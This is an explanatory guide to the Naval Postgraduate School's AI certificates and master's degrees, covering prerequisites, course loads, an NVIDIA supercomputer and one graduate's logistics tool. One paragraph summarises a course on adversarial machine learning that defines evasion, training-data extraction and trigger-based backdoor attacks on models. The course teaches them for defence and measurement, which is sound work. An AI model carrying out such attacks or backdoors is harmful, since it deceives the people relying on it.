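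Some courses have prerequisites beyond some experience of programming. Students must take OA2801 before OA3801, and OA3103 before *OA4106 Advanced Data Analysis*. The certificate therefore makes most sense as an addition to a quantitative degree, such as the master's in operations research.

The AI certificate would suit a civilian program manager in Norfolk who has to choose between two systems for predicting engine failures, because she would learn how to question each supplier's tests. It would not suit her colleague, an analyst who has years of engine records and wants to build the prediction model himself, because he could complete the certificate without writing a program. Curriculum 269 would suit an officer studying operations research in Monterey who wants to build such models, but not the program manager, who has no background in statistics and cannot leave Norfolk.

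The analyst should look at curriculum 268 instead. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Data Science Certificate* lists four distance courses, taken one per quarter, starting each winter. The certificate also requires statistics and programming. The school's flyer for the 2024 cohort listed tuition of $2,600 per course and classes on Wednesdays from 2 to 5 p.m. Eastern time. Many students would need their supervisor's permission to attend at that hour.

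Resident students who do not program can take the *Data Literacy Certificate* (curriculum 199), which teaches managers to clean data, build simple statistical models, and understand the basic structure of neural networks and LLMs.

| Certificate | Where | Length | Courses | Programming needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Military Use (128/129) | Distance or resident | 12 months | 4 | No |
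| Data Science (268) | Distance | 12 months | 4 | Yes |
| Operational Data Science and Statistical Machine Learning (269) | Resident | 12 months | 5 | Yes |
| Data Literacy (199) | Resident | 9 months | 3 | No |

### Turning certificates into a master's degree

Students can combine distance certificates into a Master of Applied Computing, curriculum 367, without writing a thesis or spending time in Monterey. Under the catalog rules in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Applied Computing*, students must complete at least three approved certificates within five years. The courses must total at least 44 credits, with at least 20 in computing subjects and at least 12 at the 4000 level. Approved certificates include AI for Military Use, Data Science, Robotics Engineering and several in cybersecurity.

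Three certificates often don't provide enough credits. In the catalog's sample plan, AI for Military Use (13 credits), Data Science (14) and Cybersecurity Fundamentals (up to 13) total at most 40, so the plan includes a fourth certificate, in space systems. Some sponsors prefer a three-course capstone project in place of the fourth certificate.

Four certificates usually require 16 courses. At one course per quarter, they take four years, which leaves a year for deployments and for waiting until the next certificate starts. The catalog gives 24 months as the typical time, but finishing 16 courses that quickly would require taking two at once, or about 20 hours of work a week. The Naval Postgraduate School's online listing, *Applied Computing*, gives 36 months, which looks more realistic for someone with a full-time job.

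Another problem with the sample plan is that OS4118, one of the Data Science courses, has four prerequisites, which the older CS4333 syllabus calls "impossible for students in our certificate program to fulfill". A student who starts with the AI certificate and knows no statistics or programming will have to learn them elsewhere or choose a different second certificate. Students who hope to continue to the degree will also need two semesters of college algebra or trigonometry, while the AI certificate requires only high-school algebra.

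### How many people finish

Few figures on the certificates are public. Two cohorts had taken the data science certificate by September 2020, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS’ Data Science, AI Certificate Programs Support DOD Workforce Development*. Ross Schuchard, an Army officer on the faculty, expected a seventh cohort to graduate by the end of summer 2022. His projection does not include the cohorts' sizes or the number of dropouts. The AI certificate was about to begin in September 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use*, by the school's accreditor, WSCUC, gives 2020 as its first year.

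Carmen Iannello and Vernon Ferrer, civilians at Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply ships, both finished the data science certificate. In *Two Military Sealift Command Teammates Earn Data Science Certificate* (Mesta, 2022), Ferrer said he had learned new ways to prepare data and expected to use them in future logistics projects. He advised applicants to brush up on Python and R before they start.

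If NPS publishes a completion rate for the AI certificate, it should base the rate on students who take CS3331, not CS4000. CS3331 is open only to people admitted to the program. Anyone eligible can take CS4000 by itself, so many CS4000 students may never have wanted the certificate.

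## Full-time master's degrees in AI, computer science and operations research

NPS has three full-time master's degrees for officers who want to work with AI in depth. The AI degree (curriculum 388) takes one year and is for people who already know computer science. The computer science degree (368) takes two years and covers most of its AI material in the second. The operations research degree (360) teaches mathematical methods for making military decisions, and some officers take a version with more data science and machine learning.

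Suppose the Navy wants underwater drones that find mines. A graduate of the AI program should be able to train a neural network to recognize mines in sonar images and shrink it to fit the drone's small computer. A computer scientist could build the software around the network and secure the drone's communications. An operations analyst could work out how many drones to send and how often to search the same channel, given how many mines the network misses.

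| | AI (388) | Computer science (368) | Operations research (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 7 quarters |
| Background needed | Computer science, including an AI course | Calculus and discrete mathematics | Single-variable calculus |
| Minimum graduate credits | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Of those, at the 4000 level | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Final work | Thesis or capstone | Thesis or capstone | Thesis |

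### The two longer degrees

Applicants for curriculum 368 need above-average grades in mathematics but no experience of computing, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Computer Science*. Students spend most of the first year on operating systems, networks, algorithms and computer architecture. They take an introductory AI course in the third quarter and one on machine learning in the fifth. Those who specialize in AI and autonomous systems then take five more courses and an elective, so about eight of the degree's 36 courses are on AI. Typical jobs for graduates include teaching at the Naval Academy, testing new systems before the fleet uses them, and working on cyber missions at the National Security Agency.

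The Navy founded the operations research program in 1951 to preserve methods that had worked well in World War II. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Operations Analysis* sets out a course in probability, statistics, simulation and optimization (finding the best use of limited resources). The program's graduates mostly become analysts who advise on budgets, equipment and war plans.

All operations analysis students learn to program and analyze data. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Operations Analysis (360)*, officers with orders to focus on data science go deeper into statistics, computing and machine learning "in lieu of traditional warfare analysis." This could leave a serious gap in their training, because an analyst who can predict equipment failures still has to judge whether the prediction would change the outcome of a campaign. Officers who want both can take the standard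 degree and try to fit in the data science certificate (269).

### Getting into the AI degree

Applicants for curriculum 388 need a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, above-average grades in mathematics and at least one AI course. New Naval Academy graduates should qualify, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's December 2025 plan. People without a degree in computer science or a related field can instead show that they have studied or worked in programming, several branches of mathematics, operating systems, databases and networking. The December plan also required these applicants to have a degree in another technical field, but the school's current catalog does not, so a history graduate who became a programmer could now apply.

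NPS may ask students with gaps in their preparation to take a 12-week refresher quarter first. It consists of introductory courses in AI and machine learning, the Harnessing AI lectures, and a course on the mathematics of machine learning. From 2027, the refresher takes place in the summer and the degree begins in the fall, so a student who takes the refresher will spend five quarters in Monterey.

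The December plan had no refresher for the 2026 class, which was to go straight into the first regular quarter. Two of the four core courses build on the refresher's machine learning course, CS3315. But Edwards (2026), in *Naval Postgraduate School Unveils AI Master's Degree Program*, reports that the pilot was for officers with either programming experience or a computer science degree. Neither guarantees any knowledge of machine learning, so unless NPS checked for it, some of the first class may have had to catch up during the hardest courses.

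### Seventeen courses, or fourteen and a thesis

NPS advertises a program of 21 courses, and DefenseScoop's *Naval Postgraduate School offering new accelerated master's degree program in AI* repeats the figure. Four of these are the refresher courses. The regular quarters have 17 slots, and a thesis takes up three, so a student who skips the refresher and writes a thesis takes 14 taught courses.

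All 14 courses are at the 4000 level, and in the current catalog they total 52 credits, far more than the formal minimum of 32. The first quarter has five courses worth 16.5 credits. School policy requires three hours of work a week per credit, so students would work about 50 hours a week that quarter. Gurminder Singh, the department chair, has warned that the program will be "quite intense".

The catalog requires every student to complete a thesis or a capstone project, although the launch announcement suggested that some could take electives instead. A thesis suits a student who wants to develop one application of AI. A student who would rather explore a broader area can take two related electives, such as "AI in War", and then complete a one-quarter capstone project that draws on them.

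The December plan put Deep Learning in the second quarter. The catalog now lists it in the third, two quarters after Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks, which sounds like a more specialized course on the same subject. The catalog also prints the fourth quarter before the third, so students should check the order with the department.

NPS had to revive Language Systems, one of the required courses. According to an NPS syllabus, the school taught the course from about 1995 to 2015 and removed it from the catalog in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new version is substantially updated to cover recent developments.

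### The four core courses

In the Naval Postgraduate School's *CS4321 Deep Learning*, students write Python programs that train deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple calculations. Each program compares the network's answer with the right one, works out how much each of the network's internal numbers contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this until the answers stop improving. Students also reproduce a state-of-the-art algorithm from a published paper. For the final project, they must split the training across several processors on a shared cluster and hand in code that other people can run.

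The course also covers Bayesian deep learning, which uses a range of plausible values for each of a network's internal numbers instead of a single value. If different values lead to different answers about an image, the system can mark its answer as doubtful. This is useful because an ordinary network may be as confident about an object unlike any in its training data as about a familiar one.

**Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning.** This course covers attacks on AI systems. An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data. A backdoor attack tampers with a model so that it works normally until it receives a trigger the attacker has chosen. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *CS4324 Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning*, students program both attacks and defenses and measure how well they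 work. Measuring is important because a defense that stops one attack may fail once the attacker knows about it.

**Trustworthy and Responsible AI.** The Naval Postgraduate School's *CS4340 Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* notes that engineers do not hold AI to the same standards of safety and reliability as other systems. Students learn methods of assurance, which are ways to gather evidence that a system will behave as intended, and the limits of those methods. For instance, tests might show that a program identifies people correctly 99 percent of the time, but not whether anyone should use it on them. Students also analyze real failures and successes and spend the whole quarter on a project. Graduates should be able to recommend against automating a task and explain why.

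In **CS4326 AI on the Edge**, students at the Naval Postgraduate School optimize models for hardware such as NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer for robots. The "edge" means small devices in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer, which may have little power and no connection to a data center. One common optimization method stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory and energy but can make the model less accurate. Students also learn federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Several ships could improve a common model this way without sending raw recordings over a weak connection.

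### One year or two

The faculty's main argument for a one-year degree is speed. Singh says the program can produce "relevant expertise for applied AI in just one year". Captain Michael Owen, who had taken over the AI Task Force by July 2026, wants graduates in the fleet as early as 2027, according to GovCIO Media & Research. An officer who started the computer science degree in September 2026 would not graduate until 2028.

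Mathias Kölsch argues that AI's value comes from connecting it to an application, which is "hard in general and usually out of scope for a graduate program". He told the Naval Postgraduate School that it can do this in a year because its students bring so much experience of military work. This is plausible for an officer who has spent eight years hunting submarines, but it doesn't apply to new Naval Academy graduates, who also qualify for the program and have hardly any experience.

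The shorter degree also saves a sponsor $27,000 in tuition. The larger saving is probably a year of the officer's time.

An officer who chooses the AI degree over the computer science degree mostly loses breadth. Students in the AI degree take no general courses on operating systems, algorithms or networks, though most should have covered these as undergraduates. Navy students in the computer science degree also take four Naval War College courses that earn them the first phase of joint professional military education. The AI schedule has no room for these courses, so officers who need them for their careers must take them at another time.

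The AI degree also leaves less time for research. It has three thesis slots of eight hours a week, all in the last two quarters, while the computer science degree has four, spread over a year. The difference in hours is modest, but a student who has to wait three months for permission to use a dataset may not be able to recover in six months, as they could in a year.

Therefore, only officers who already know computer science have a real choice between the one-year and two-year degrees. The one-year degree is usually better for them, since much of the first year of the longer degree would repeat what they know. I would recommend the two-year degree to those whose next job depends on original research, and to officers without a computer science background.

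The Navy is also trying a two-year program at MIT, called 2N6, that combines a master's degree in mechanical engineering with an AI certificate. MIT plans to run it as a pilot for at least two years, with only U.S. Navy officers in the first class. Subjects include AI for manufacturing, design, and autonomous vessels on and under the water. The program would suit an officer who will help design ships or underwater vehicles. The NPS degree covers far more about AI itself, including how to attack and defend it.

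### The supercomputer and the companies behind it

The Naval Postgraduate School reports that it signed a cooperative research and development agreement with NVIDIA on November 19, 2024. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Postgraduate School Leverages AI and Simulation Technologies to Drive Innovation* (2024) announced the agreement two weeks later as a way to improve teaching and research. The agreement gives students and faculty access to NVIDIA's training materials and Omniverse, its software for building detailed simulations.

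On July 22, 2026, NPS launched a donated DGX GB300 supercomputer worth $15 million. It has 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training AI. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300* lists planned uses that include adapting LLMs for naval planning, training groups of AI agents in fleet tactics, and making AI systems harder to fool.

In *Military’s largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base*, Seck (2026) calls the school's supercomputer the Pentagon's most powerful. The school claims only that the machine is the first of its model in the U.S. military. Any ranking would depend on the kind of calculation. The machine reaches its top speed, about a billion billion operations a second, only with very imprecise four-bit numbers. It is a third as fast with eight-bit numbers, and weather simulations usually need much more precision than eight bits.

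According to NVIDIA, more than 1,500 resident students and 600 faculty members have access to the GB300, or about 29 people for each GPU. Most of them will rarely need it, but Trenton Hancock, NPS's chief information officer, says in the school's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* that NPS will have to "carefully manage demand" at first. MeriTalk reports that students in modeling and simulation courses can start on their own computers, move up to Dell clusters with four GPUs each, and use the GB300 only for the biggest problems.

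NVIDIA has an interest in having officers learn on its machines, because they may later help choose what the Pentagon buys. Dell and Sterling Computers, which supplied other equipment, have the same interest. The school's fundraising foundation honored all three companies in *NPS Foundation names NVIDIA, Dell Technologies and Sterling as Corporate Partners* (2025). MeriTalk's enthusiastic article quotes only NPS staff. None of this is a reason to refuse a free supercomputer. Much of what students learn should carry over to other companies' products, since the core courses use tools such as PyTorch that also run on rival chips. But NPS would do well to have students compare NVIDIA's hardware with a competitor's before they recommend either.

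The same companies are involved in the Digital Trident AI Challenge, which pays for faculty and students to work on military problems. The Naval Postgraduate School Foundation's *Naval Postgraduate School receives funding to accelerate AI for national security challenges* (2025) announced the first awards, a total of $825,000 for seven of the 38 teams that applied, or about $118,000 per team for a year's work. One team is trying to detect unmanned vehicles without sending a signal that would reveal the detector. Another wants to keep drones in the air for longer. The challenge encourages teams to use NVIDIA's technology, so it is a less neutral test of what AI can do for the Navy than an open competition would be.

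### The first class and its jobs

Naval Information Forces planned to send 20 sailors and Marines to the first AI class, according to Edwards. If they started in July 2026 as scheduled, they will finish in mid-2027. There is no public confirmation that the class began on time or that all 20 enrolled. The school's long announcement of its supercomputer, published that July, does not mention the students.

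The command has been choosing billets for these officers in operational units. Randy Pugh told an interviewer in May that they would teach their colleagues what AI can and cannot do, and act as "change agents" who speed up its adoption. The job makes some sense, though it is surprising for people who will have spent a year learning to build and attack neural networks. A unit is more likely to believe a warning about an AI product from someone who can take the product apart. But if commanders judge the officers by how much AI their units adopt, the officers will have little reason to use what they learned about when not to automate.

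It would also help if the Navy could find these officers for later jobs. The Navy gives graduates of the computer science and operations research degrees a subspecialty code, which marks them as qualified for certain billets. A code for applied AI exists, and MIT designed 2N6 to satisfy it, but the NPS catalog does not list a subspecialty code for the AI degree.

### Major Mohr's logistics tool

The AI degree has no graduates yet, so the best example of an NPS degree in use is that of Major Nickolas Mohr, a Marine who graduated from the computer science program in September 2025. The school's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG* describes his thesis and what he did next.

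Mohr wanted a program that could read the logs of simulated cyberattacks and determine whether each attack had succeeded. There were hundreds of logs with thousands of lines each, too many to check by hand. But there were too few real logs to train a model well, because even government organizations rarely share them. So he and his team made artificial logs, some with ordinary programs and some with LLMs. They trained the model on 75 percent of the data, tested it on the rest, and compared the results for real logs, artificial logs and mixtures of the two. The comparison was necessary because a model can score well on artificial logs just by learning patterns specific to the program that wrote them. The article gives no accuracy figures. The artificial data were not part of the original plan, and a student with six months for a thesis might not have had time to add them.

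In November 2025 Mohr joined the 2nd Marine Logistics Group in North Carolina, whose commander wanted to know how much work the group could take on. Mohr began building the Logistics Capacity Estimator. A planner enters what an operation needs, such as 300 Marines with certain ranks and skills, plus vehicles and radios. The tool compares this with current data on a battalion and shows what is missing. Planners previously had to piece the answer together from spreadsheets that were often out of date.

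Despite the article's headline, Mohr was still developing the tool in mid-2026. The part he describes also involves little AI, because comparing a list of needs with a list of supplies does not require machine learning. He hopes to add machine learning later to predict shortages from five years of personnel records. So far he has relied on being able to turn a vague question into one that data can answer, which he says he learned from his thesis. He also knows that the data are incomplete. For example, a Marine who has just come back from two deployments in a row looks available in the records but may be exhausted.

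The group's chief of staff, Colonel Daniel Coleman, says Mohr uses what he learned at NPS every day. Mohr's case shows that an officer can go from the degree to a relevant job within two months and find a useful problem there. It is weak evidence about the typical graduate, because NPS chose to write about him and has every reason to choose a success. A fairer test would include everyone who graduated with him, even those whose next job had nothing to do with computers.
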